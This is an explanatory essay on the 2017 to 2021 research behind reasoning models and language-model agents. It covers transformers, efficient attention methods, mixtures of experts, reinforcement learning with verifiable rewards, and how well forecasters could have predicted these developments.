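# The research of 2017 to 2021 behind reasoning models and language-model agents, and whether it could have been forecast

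## What reasoning models and agents are, and what it would mean to have predicted them

A reasoning model is an AI system that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal in a loop: it takes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next action. Most of the leading AI products of late 2026 do both. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which anyone could download. Researchers had published most of the techniques inside these systems by the end of 2021, in then largely separate lines of work that included machine translation, board games and text prediction. How much of what followed could an informed reader of that research have forecast?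 This is easier to settle than most questions about foresight because the papers and some of the predictions are dated.

### How a language model learns

Both kinds of system are built on a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. To train a network, a computer runs an example through it, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps many millions of times, moving to the next example each time.

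A language model is a neural network that learns in this way to predict the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *A History of Large Language Models*, an essay on the academic roots of the field, writes the principle as a product of probabilities. For a text of three words it comes to this:

P(w1, w2, w3) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × P(w3 | w1, w2)

The upright bar means "given". The essay's example is a Virginia Woolf sentence that begins "Intellectual freedom". Given "Intellectual", the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "freedom", so a probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 and one in a hundred gives 4.6. To produce new text, the computer draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

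*Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages in which developers build a modern system. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as instructions paired with good responses. Most current systems then go through reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. The model produces its own attempts instead of learning to copy a given text. Each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce what earned a higher one. The reward can come from a second network that has learned which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check.

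All of this takes compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, and bigger networks need more. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 117 million parameters for GPT-1, OpenAI's language model of June 2018. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion eight months later, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

### Reasoning and acting

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert uses this example question: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? A reasoning model lists the eight primes, adds them one at a time, and puts 77 in a marked place at the end. During training, a short program compares that final number with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Code is checked with software tests, such as whether a function for Fibonacci numbers returns 55 for the tenth. Researchers call these verifiable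 rewards, a term from a project in which Lambert took part. The developers sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat the process, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same problems, whereas ordinary fine-tuning passes over its data once or twice.

The behaviour also appears with requests that have no right answer. When asked for a short poem about a goldfish, an ordinary DeepSeek model just wrote one, while R1 first wrote several paragraphs about bowls, fins and rhyme schemes. On a hard problem this preliminary text can run to thousands of tokens, and results tend to improve as it gets longer. Using more compute while answering to get better answers is called inference-time scaling.

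To make an agent, developers wrap a model in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that passes the model's commands to a terminal or a browser and returns the results as new text. Suppose the goal is to fix a program that crashes. The agent runs the program, and the scaffold returns an error message. The agent then opens the relevant file, changes a line and runs the program again, which reveals a different fault that the first one had hidden. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives this kind of debugging as the prototype of a task that takes several hours. The loop also changes what developers train on. Zhang and colleagues point out that a chatbot learns from pairs of instruction and response, while an agent learns from whole sequences of states, actions and observations.

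The most striking result from such systems so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof working with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Ordinary research work is speeding up too. In the pilot experiment of METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using the older Opus 4.6 got in eight.

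Models do less well on work that a computer cannot mark. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. METR had models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This difference in performance follows the training method fairly closely, since reinforcement learning is hardest to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

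### The milestones

Each date is the month in which the work first became public.

| Month | Milestone | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Sparsely gated mixture of experts (Google) | A router activates only a few of many sub-networks for each token |
| May 2017 | Expert iteration (University College London) | Search finds good moves in a board game, and a network learns to imitate them |
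| June 2017 | Transformer (Google) | A network built on attention, by which each token draws information from other tokens |
| June 2017 | Learning from human preferences (OpenAI, DeepMind) | The reward comes from people's choices between pairs of short clips |
| August 2017 | World of Bits (Stanford, OpenAI) | Agents operate web pages by mouse and keyboard |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind) | Superhuman Go from self-play, without human games |
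| June 2018 | GPT-1 (OpenAI) | Next-token pretraining of a transformer, then fine-tuning for each task |
| October 2018 | BERT (Google) | Pretraining by filling in hidden words |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | One model attempts many tasks from a prompt alone |
| September 2019 | Preference training for language models (OpenAI) | Human choices steer the text that a language model writes |
| October 2019 | T5 (Google) | Every language task becomes text in, text out |
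| January 2020 | Scaling laws (OpenAI) | Formulas relate prediction error to model size, data and compute |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | The model picks up tasks from a few examples in the prompt |
| September 2020 | GPT-f (OpenAI) | A language model writes formal proofs that a program checks |
| January 2021 | Switch Transformer (Google) | Mixture of experts passes a trillion parameters |
| July 2021 | Codex (OpenAI) | A language model writes code, and software tests score it |
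| October 2021 | Verifiers for school mathematics (OpenAI) | A second model ranks many attempted solutions |
| November 2021 | Scratchpads (Google) | Models learn to write out intermediate steps |
| December 2021 | WebGPT (OpenAI) | A language model searches the web and cites what it finds |
| *Later* | | |
| January 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting (Google) | Worked examples in the prompt draw out step-by-step answers |
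| January 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Preference training makes a model follow instructions |
| March 2022 | STaR (Stanford, Google) | A model trains on its own reasoning where the answer came out right |
| May 2022 | FlashAttention (Stanford) | The same attention, computed with far less movement of data |
| October 2022 | ReAct (Princeton, Google) | Written reasoning alternates with the use of tools |
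| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | Large-scale RL trains long chains of thought |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | A similar result, with downloadable parameters and a published method |

Some famous papers appeared just after the five years ended. The chain-of-thought paper and InstructGPT came out four weeks into 2022, and FlashAttention five months into it. The cut-off matters little for chain of thought, because scratchpads, which work on much the same principle, had appeared two months earlier.

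The work in the later rows combined these lines of research. ReAct combined written reasoning with action, and o1 and R1 combined written reasoning with reinforcement learning that used automatic checks. Lambert sees the core change in reasoning models as a reallocation among existing training stages, more than as a new kind of RL. He attributes the timing to the underlying models, which several lines of evidence suggest were not capable enough for this training until about 2024.

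### Direction, method and timing

A forecast of all this could have been right about direction (which capability would arrive), method (which technique would produce it) or timing. A forecast can easily get one of these right and another wrong. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Tao was right about the direction but off by 24 years on the timing.

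At the end of 2016, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made something close to a forecast about method. He told the field's main conference that if intelligence was a cake, learning from unlabelled data was the bulk of it, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. Lambert thinks modern language models largely fit this picture, though he adds that reinforcement learning has since become more than a cherry. LeCun gave no dates, so nobody can score the remark on timing.

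Williams also reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had put a 10% chance on another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026. (The Millennium problems are a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis.) One proof does not refute that forecast, because events that a good forecaster rates at 10% should happen one time in ten. Only a run of such misses would count strongly against the forecasters. A forecast deserves credit for how much it ruled out, so a prediction that computers will get better at language deserves almost none, because it is nearly certain to come true.

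The strongest evidence that somebody foresaw a development is a dated public prediction, because its author fixed the wording before the outcome was known. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, published one on January 14, 2026, about METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds half the time. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative with ten months of the year left.

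Even this forecast can be scored only roughly. The 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 systems and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a factor of ten. Still, anyone can look up what Cotra wrote and argue about how wrong it was.

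A published idea is weaker evidence. It shows that a technique was available to an informed reader, but not that anyone expected it to succeed. In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural network that predicted the next word, and *A History of Large Language Models* finds no real conceptual difference between it and today's leading models. Yet n-gram models, which estimate the next word from the few words just before it, remained the practical standard for years. According to a 2012 paper quoted in the essay, neural language models were still "far less widely used than n-gram models" because training took weeks. A reader in 2010 could have known Bengio's model well and still reasonably expected it not to succeed.

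Last comes recollection, what people say afterwards that they or others expected.

### Hindsight and the ideas that failed

Recollection ranks so low because of hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate, once an outcome is known, how much one knew beforehand. Psychologists found a classic case around Richard Nixon's surprise visit to China. *Postdiction* recounts that people whose predictions were recorded at the time later overestimated how well they had foreseen the restoration of US-China relations.

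*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* measures the effect. Participants gave the actual outcome an average probability of 60.66% when told to judge with hindsight and 49.54% when told to judge with foresight, so the point of view alone made the outcome seem about eleven points more likely. Those who judged with hindsight first, and so already knew the outcome, lowered their estimates from 58.85% to 49.22% when then told to judge with foresight. This suggests that deliberately reasoning from what was known at the time can undo a good part of the distortion, although *Postdiction* describes the bias as difficult to correct.

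Learning an outcome can also distort people's memory of what they expected. According to *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?*, the news may damage the memory of the old judgment or make it harder to reach, or people may rebuild the judgment by starting from the outcome and adjusting too little. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* compared the expectations participants stated in advance with those they later recalled, and found that the recalled ones had moved towards what happened by an estimated 7.2 points. Yet the same people rated the outcomes as less foreseeable afterwards than before, so hindsight does not always make events look inevitable. The shift in memory is the relevant effect when a researcher says, years later, that they had expected reasoning models all along.

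Written records help correct for faulty memory but not for selection, since the table includes only ideas that turned out to matter. Suppose that 100 research ideas had equally encouraging early results in 2021 and that ten of them ended up in today's systems. A historian who studies only those ten may conclude that encouraging early results predicted success, when only one in ten ideas with such results succeeded. A reader in 2021 would have seen all 100 and had no way to pick out the ten. To judge whether the path was predictable, we need to know what the ideas that weren't adopted looked like at the time, and whether anyone could have told them apart from the ones that were.

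## The transformer and the search for faster attention

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and nearly every large language model since then has used it. Its central operation, attention, requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Between 2019 and 2021 researchers proposed dozens of substitutes that needed less computation, but most found few users. This history therefore includes both an idea that succeeded beyond anyone's plans and a good sample of ideas that looked promising in 2020 but had little influence for years.

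### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that was 512 long in the original model. Attention multiplies this vector by three matrices of learned parameters and so produces three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes what information would help with this token, the key describes what the token has to offer, and the value is the information itself. For one token, the calculation has four steps:

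1. Multiply the token's query by the key of every token, entry by entry, and add up the products. This dot product is the score, and it is high when the two vectors point the same way.
2. Divide each score by √d, where d is the length of the query.
3. Apply the softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total. This gives positive weights that add up to one.
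4. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add them together.

Suppose a text has three tokens, the scores after step 2 are 1, 3 and 2, and the values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30. The exponentials are 2.72, 20.09 and 7.39, which add up to 30.19. The weights are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the output is about 21.5. A computer does this for all tokens at once by stacking the queries, keys and values into matrices Q, K and V, with one row per token:

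Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The product QKᵀ is a table of every query's score with every key. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) added the division by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. Without it, scores of 8 or more, positive or negative, would be common in the paper's model, where d = 64. The softmax would then put almost all the weight on one token, leaving very little error signal for training.

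The original transformer runs eight such calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices. In one sentence that the team plotted, many heads linked the word "making" to the later words "more difficult". A small network then processes each token separately, and the model repeats both steps in every layer. Attention ignores word order, so the model adds a pattern of numbers to each token's vector that encodes its position. When a model learns to predict text, the software sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so the model can't see the tokens it has to predict.

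### What the 2017 paper removed and what it kept

Before the transformer, most neural translation systems were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries what it has read forward in a single vector. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a chip that can do thousands of multiplications at once sits idle much of the time. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence, so that each layer processes all tokens of a training text together.

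Attention was by then three years old. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had added it to a recurrent translator in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Earlier recurrent translators compressed each source sentence, whatever its length, into one vector of fixed length. Theirs kept a vector for each source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 17.82 to 26.75, and quality held up even on sentences of 50 words or more. Simpler forms of attention soon followed. *Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, describes one that can score source words with a plain dot product and saves computation by covering only a window of the source sentence.

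In June 2016, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues published *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, which used attention without recurrence on a smaller problem, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their model matched the 86.3% accuracy of an LSTM-based rival with about a ninth of the parameters. Accuracy rose to 86.8% when they also applied attention among the words of a single sentence, as a transformer layer does. Like the 2017 transformer paper, they argued that their approach let a computer process all the words in parallel. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the four researchers, later proposed replacing recurrence with attention in translation too, and became a co-author of the 2017 paper.

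The larger of the two 2017 transformers scored 28.4 BLEU from English to German, two points above the best earlier system, and 41.8 from English to French. It trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors (GPUs). The smaller model scored 27.3 in German with about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ training operations, while ConvS2S, a rival published a month earlier, scored 25.16 with about 9.6 × 10¹⁸. ConvS2S also avoided recurrence but relied on convolutions, which combine each token with its near neighbours. In French, the smaller transformer scored 38.1, below ConvS2S's 40.46.

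### Why long texts are expensive

Attention computes a score for every pair of query and key, so a text twice as long needs four times as many scores. Each head computes a million scores for 1,000 tokens and ten billion for 100,000 tokens. At two bytes each, ten billion scores take up 20 GB, and a large model has thousands of heads.

In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues estimated that an attention layer takes about n²m operations and a recurrent layer about nm², where n is the number of tokens and m is the number of entries in each token's vector. Attention therefore takes fewer operations when the text has fewer tokens than the vector has entries. Their base model used vectors with 512 entries, and few sentences come anywhere near 512 tokens, so the quadratic growth in n hardly mattered at the time. For longer inputs, they suggested letting each token attend only to nearby tokens, and wrote that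 they planned to try it.

### Cheaper approximations

The first well-known attempt, *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (Child, Gray and colleagues, 2019), used a fixed pattern that split the work between two heads. In a text of 10,000 tokens, one head covers the previous 100 positions and the other covers every hundredth position, so each token needs about 200 scores instead of up to 10,000. Information can get from any token to any later one in two steps, and the total computation grows as n√n, where n is the number of tokens. This worked for images and some music, where related points recur at regular distances. Related points in text don't, and the team found that the network could fail to pass information to where it was needed. For text they instead used a pattern in which a few positions at the end of each block of 128 or 256 tokens summarize the block for all later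 tokens.

Longformer (2020) has each token attend to a window of neighbours, and its computation grows linearly with the length of the text, according to *Recent Advances in Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2024). GPT-3, the most prominent model of 2020, also used fixed attention patterns, alternating layers of full attention with layers of sparse local attention.

*Reformer* (Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya, 2020) instead chooses tokens by content. The softmax gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a query needs only the few keys most similar to it. To find them without computing every score, Reformer sorts the vectors into buckets using a random rotation. Similar vectors usually land in the same bucket, and the model compares tokens only within buckets, so the computation grows as n log n. Reformer also uses one vector as both query and key, which, according to the survey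 *Efficient Transformers* (2020), reduces the computation needed to produce queries, keys and values by a third.

The random sorting sometimes separates vectors that belong together. Kitaev and colleagues tested this on a task of copying a sequence of symbols. A model trained with full attention fell to 52.5% accuracy when they switched it to one round of sorting, but reached 94.8% with eight rounds. A model trained with four rounds got 100% when tested with eight. An approximation of this kind can work well, but a developer has to adopt it before training.

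Linformer and Performer, also from 2020, changed how attention is calculated. Linformer blends the keys and values of the whole text into a fixed number of mixtures, such as 256, and compares each query only with those. Performer approximates the exponential in the softmax with a product of two transformed vectors, φ(q)·φ(k). The computer can then multiply the transformed keys by the values first, instead of building the table QKᵀ, which has a row and a column for every token. If the transformed keys and the values have 64 entries each, the result is a table of 64 × 64 numbers, however long the text is. This method, called linear attention, tends to blur details that full attention could pick out exactly, because one small table has to represent the entire text.

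*Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019), by one of the transformer's inventors, addressed a different bottleneck. A model writes its output one token at a time, and for each new token the chip has to reload the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Shazeer let all eight heads share one set of keys and values, while each kept its own queries. The time to generate a token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, and BLEU fell only from 26.7 to 26.5. Using fewer or smaller heads, the more obvious way to shrink the keys and values, lowered BLEU by between 0.5 and 0.9 points. Sharing caught on, usually in a milder form called grouped-query attention, where each group of heads shares one set of keys and values.

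### Exact attention in little memory

By 2022 few developers had adopted the approximate methods. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) attributed this largely to the methods' focus on reducing arithmetic. A modern GPU often spends more time moving numbers than multiplying them, and many of the methods were no faster in practice. Nvidia's A100, a leading chip of the time, had at least 40 GB of main memory, and each of its 108 processors had 192 KB of its own memory, which was about ten times faster. Ordinary attention writes the full table of scores to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes out the weights, and reads those again for the weighted sum.

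The obvious remedy is to work through the table in small pieces that fit into the fast memory. The softmax seems to forbid this, because it divides by a total over all tokens, and that total is unknown until the last score is in. Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, got around the problem with running sums. Their program goes through the tokens in order and keeps only the highest score so far, the sum of the exponentials, and the sum of the values weighted by those exponentials. It subtracts the highest score before taking each exponential, since a score of 89 would already overflow the usual number formats. When a new highest score appears, the program shrinks both old sums to match. Here are the three tokens from the earlier example:

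| Token | Score | Value | Highest score so far | Sum of exponentials | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 3 | 1 × 0.135 + 1 = 1.135 | 10 × 0.135 + 20 = 21.35 |
| 3 | 2 | 30 | 3 | 1.135 + 0.368 = 1.503 | 21.35 + 30 × 0.368 = 32.39 |

The second token raises the highest score from 1 to 3, so the program multiplies the old sums by e¹⁻³, or 0.135. The third token's score is one below the maximum, so its weight is e²⁻³, or 0.368. Dividing the weighted sum of the values, 32.39, by the sum of the weights, 1.503, gives about 21.5, as before. The same rule can merge whole blocks of tokens, so the program never has to store the full table.

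For a text of 16,384 tokens on one of Google's chips, the extra memory fell from 1 GB to 17 MB. Ordinary attention ran out of memory at 65,536 tokens, while the new version handled a million. The new version was no faster, and on the longer texts where the two could be compared, it ran about 10% slower, or about a third slower in the calculations needed for training.

FlashAttention brought the speed five months later by doing the running softmax inside the fast memory of a GPU. In a test on a mid-sized GPT-2, it needed 13% more arithmetic than ordinary attention, because it recalculates scores during training instead of storing them. But it moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. Its output is the same, so it can replace ordinary attention without any loss of quality. The arithmetic still grows with the square of the length, and Dao and colleagues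 found that some approximations, including Linformer, began to run faster beyond about 1,000 tokens. Even so, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, rates this form of exact attention as competitive in speed with approximate methods.

None of the ideas was new. Kitaev and colleagues had pointed out in January 2020 that the whole score table need not be held in memory at once, and had used this to run their own full-attention baselines. A 2019 paper had moved the division in the softmax to the end, but Rabe and Staats learned this only after publishing their first draft. They wrote that the trick appeared to have been "simply overlooked by the community".

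### What models use in 2025 and 2026

As late as mid-2023, no approximate design had displaced full attention outside a few niches. That has since changed, at least among models with a published design. (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about the attention in their leading models.)

DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in 2025, brought back sparse attention. A small component called an indexer, which needs little compute, picks out the most relevant earlier tokens, and the main attention covers only those. The indexer selects tokens by content, unlike the fixed patterns of 2019, and it is trained to do so, whereas Reformer relied on random rotations. DeepSeek had already reduced the work of reloading keys and values by compressing them into one short vector per token.

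Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, also from 2025, go further by bringing back recurrence. Most of the layers that connect tokens are Mamba-2 layers, which are closely related to linear attention and carry a state of constant size from one token to the next. A few full-attention layers remain to retrieve details exactly. The models accept up to a million tokens, and the smallest produces text 3.3 times as fast as a model of similar size from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

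The incentive is stronger than it was in 2020, because reasoning models and agents generate very long texts, and with full attention each new token takes more computation than the one before. Full attention has improved too. FlashAttention-4 (2026) targets Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which multiply more than twice as fast as the previous generation but compute exponentials no faster. This had made the softmax the bottleneck, so FlashAttention-4 approximates some of the exponentials on other units of the chip.

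### A jump or a step on a trend?

Forecasters who extrapolate trends will do badly if progress depends on rare breaks rather than many small improvements. People have disputed for years whether the transformer was such a break. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued about it online in 2021. Christiano did not count the move from LSTMs to transformers as a break, because its measured effect was not that large. Branwen replied that almost nobody had ever trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, since the gains faded at about that size. Without transformers, Branwen argued, OpenAI would have spent millions on a recurrent GPT-3, seen little improvement, and given up. Christiano answered that nobody can observe what would have happened. He added that LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017, and that researchers would have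 kept improving whatever worked.

Erik Jenner, another safety researcher, later used the publication record to defend the gradual view. Attention came three years before the transformer, attention within a single text came in between, and the 2017 paper combined several separate improvements. A study from December 2017 had also shown that the error of LSTM language models falls along a smooth curve as training data grows, so predictable scaling did not begin with transformers. Jenner did consider neural translation a real break, because from 2014 it quickly overtook complex systems designed by hand. Benchmark records also favour the gradual view. Scores on the Penn Treebank, an old test of next-word prediction, improved at about the same rate from 2014 to 2018, both before and after the first transformers arrived.

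Experiments can settle part of this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters and fitted the same kind of scaling law to both:

error = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α came out at 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. Halving the removable part of the error therefore takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a transformer, so the gap widens with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the weaker of the two performance levels the team compared, and 29 times as much to reach the stronger. Extending the curves gives a factor of about 77 at the compute budgets of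 2017. At those of 2023 it is 352, even for a transformer with none of the later refinements. Those refinements barely changed the exponent, which was 0.089 for a transformer built to an early recipe.

On this evidence, Branwen was right that the two designs respond differently to compute. Christiano's description fits what people could see at small scale, where a steeper curve looks like another modest improvement. This may also be why the benchmark records show no bend. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more punctuated than smooth, and they warn that researchers can easily miss such an advance until someone runs a large experiment.

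The larger factors are much less certain than the smaller ones. The 2023 figure comes from extending the curves to amounts of compute tens of thousands of times larger than those in the experiments. The team estimated the total gain from all innovations at 3,360 times, but this ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by a quarter. Their LSTM was also a plain one without attention, so the gain measured for the transformer includes the 2014 advance of adding attention, and the history that Christiano had in mind remains untested. Counting only operations, on the other hand, understates the transformer's advantage, because it leaves out the ability to process a text in parallel, which was the main reason for building it.

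### What a reader could have foreseen

By the end of 2016 the direction was fairly clear. Parikh and colleagues had shown that attention could work without recurrence, and several groups were trying to build translators that process all tokens at once. It was less clear which method would win. ConvS2S was good evidence for convolutions in May 2017, and a recurrent network with expert layers had the best German translation score of any single model before the transformer, 26.03. A forecaster who picked attention could easily have been wrong. Even the transformer's inventors, who planned to apply it to images, audio and video, did not mention training it on huge amounts of unlabelled text, as later researchers did.

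The move toward longer texts was also foreseeable. In April 2019 Child and colleagues wrote that attention could in principle handle a million tokens or more, and models that accept a million tokens now exist. But a forecast based on the number of papers in late 2020 would have picked the wrong method. Most of the effort was going into approximations of attention, while for the next few years the field used exact attention with better use of memory. The same forecast would have looked much better by 2025, when sparse and linear attention returned in forms that keep some full attention or learn which tokens to select.

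The timing was the hardest part to forecast. The running softmax needed no new chip or mathematics, and somebody could have combined it with the fast memory of a GPU in 2018. Nobody did so until 2022 because few people who designed attention methods also counted how often the chip read from its memory, and a forecaster could not have predicted from any trend line when one of them would start.

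## Mixtures of experts

Most of a transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward networks, the small networks that process each token separately after attention. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces one such network with many, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. The model can then have many more parameters with hardly any more arithmetic per token. Google researchers published the modern form in January 2017, five months before the transformer, but it became the usual design for large open models only around 2025.

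### How a router chooses experts

Mixtures of experts date from 1991, when Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. In early versions, the mixture was the whole model, and every expert contributed to every answer. In 2013, Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever used mixtures as layers in a deeper network, and hinted in their conclusion that skipping most of the experts could save computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues skipped most of the experts on a large scale in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017).

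Their layer has a router, a matrix of learned parameters that gives every expert a score for each token. The layer keeps the k highest scores, turns them into weights with the softmax, and adds up the weighted outputs of those k experts:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its weight. Suppose a layer has eight experts, k is 2, and the highest scores are 3 for one expert and 2 for another. The softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the two experts output 10 and 20, the layer outputs 12.7, and the layer does not run the other six. Because the weights multiply the outputs, training can adjust the router together with the experts. If more weight on the first expert would have reduced the error, training raises its score.

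Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has this layout. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), it has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for any one token. Those two figures are enough to work out the rest. Let s be the parameters that every token uses, mostly in attention, and e the parameters of one expert added up over all layers:

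s + 8e = 47 billion
s + 2e = 13 billion

Subtracting gives 6e = 34 billion, so e is about 5.7 billion and s about 1.7 billion. Each token requires about as much arithmetic as in a 13-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The chips still have to hold all 47 billion parameters in memory.

### Keeping all the experts busy

Unless something prevents it, a router soon sends nearly all tokens to the same few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early improves faster, which raises its scores and brings it still more tokens. Shazeer and colleagues found that in a model with 256 experts, the busiest handled 17.8 times the average load. Adding two balancing terms to the training error reduced that to 1.14 times. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next word, fell from 39.8 to 35.6. Imbalance also wastes hardware, because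 the experts run on different chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used a simpler balancing loss:

loss = α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it, and α is 0.01. If eight experts share the work evenly, every f and P is 1/8 and the loss equals α. If one expert gets all the tokens and all the probability, the loss is 8α. Training can't change f directly, because f comes from counting tokens, but it can change P. Since the formula multiplies each P by its f, the penalty pushes hardest on the probabilities of the busiest experts.

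Each expert also has a fixed limit on the number of tokens it can process. With 1,024 tokens and eight experts, an even share is 128 tokens, and a margin of 25% raises the limit to 160. Tokens over the limit skip the experts and go on to the next layer unchanged. In the Switch experiments this typically happened to less than 1% of tokens.

### From recurrent networks to a trillion parameters

The transformer didn't exist yet in January 2017, so Shazeer and colleagues placed their layer between two LSTM layers. With computation per word held roughly constant, a model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity than one without the extra capacity. The same model beat the best published result for the same number of training passes, with 6% of the computation. On a corpus of 100 billion words, performance improved up to 68 billion parameters and got worse at 137 billion. The previous record-holder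 had 151 million parameters, not counting its input and output tables. The team wrote that its goal was "a trillion-parameter model on a trillion-word corpus" and that this should be possible with more hardware.

*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) put the experts inside a transformer, replacing every other feed-forward network with them. The model had 600 billion parameters and translated 100 languages into English. Training took four days on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips, or 22 core-years. A dense model with 2.3 billion parameters took 235.5 core-years and translated less well. This is a very large reduction in computing time, but translation from 100 languages is about the most favourable task for specialized sub-networks.

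Fedus and colleagues then showed that one active expert was enough, although the 2017 team had conjectured that a router needs at least two to learn by comparison. Switch models reached the quality of T5, Google's dense model of 2019, up to seven times faster on the same hardware. The largest had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts per layer, and matched the biggest T5 in a quarter of the time.

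It also had problems. A version with 395 billion parameters, which did much more computation per token than the 1.6-trillion-parameter model, was sometimes unstable in training, and the team did not finish training it. Total parameter count was evidently a poor guide to ability, and better text prediction didn't always carry over to other tasks. After fine-tuning, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model scored 87.7 on SQuAD, a reading test, while the 395-billion-parameter model scored 89.6. On SuperGLUE, a set of harder language tasks, the partly trained 395-billion-parameter model scored 87.5 and the dense T5 scored 89.3.

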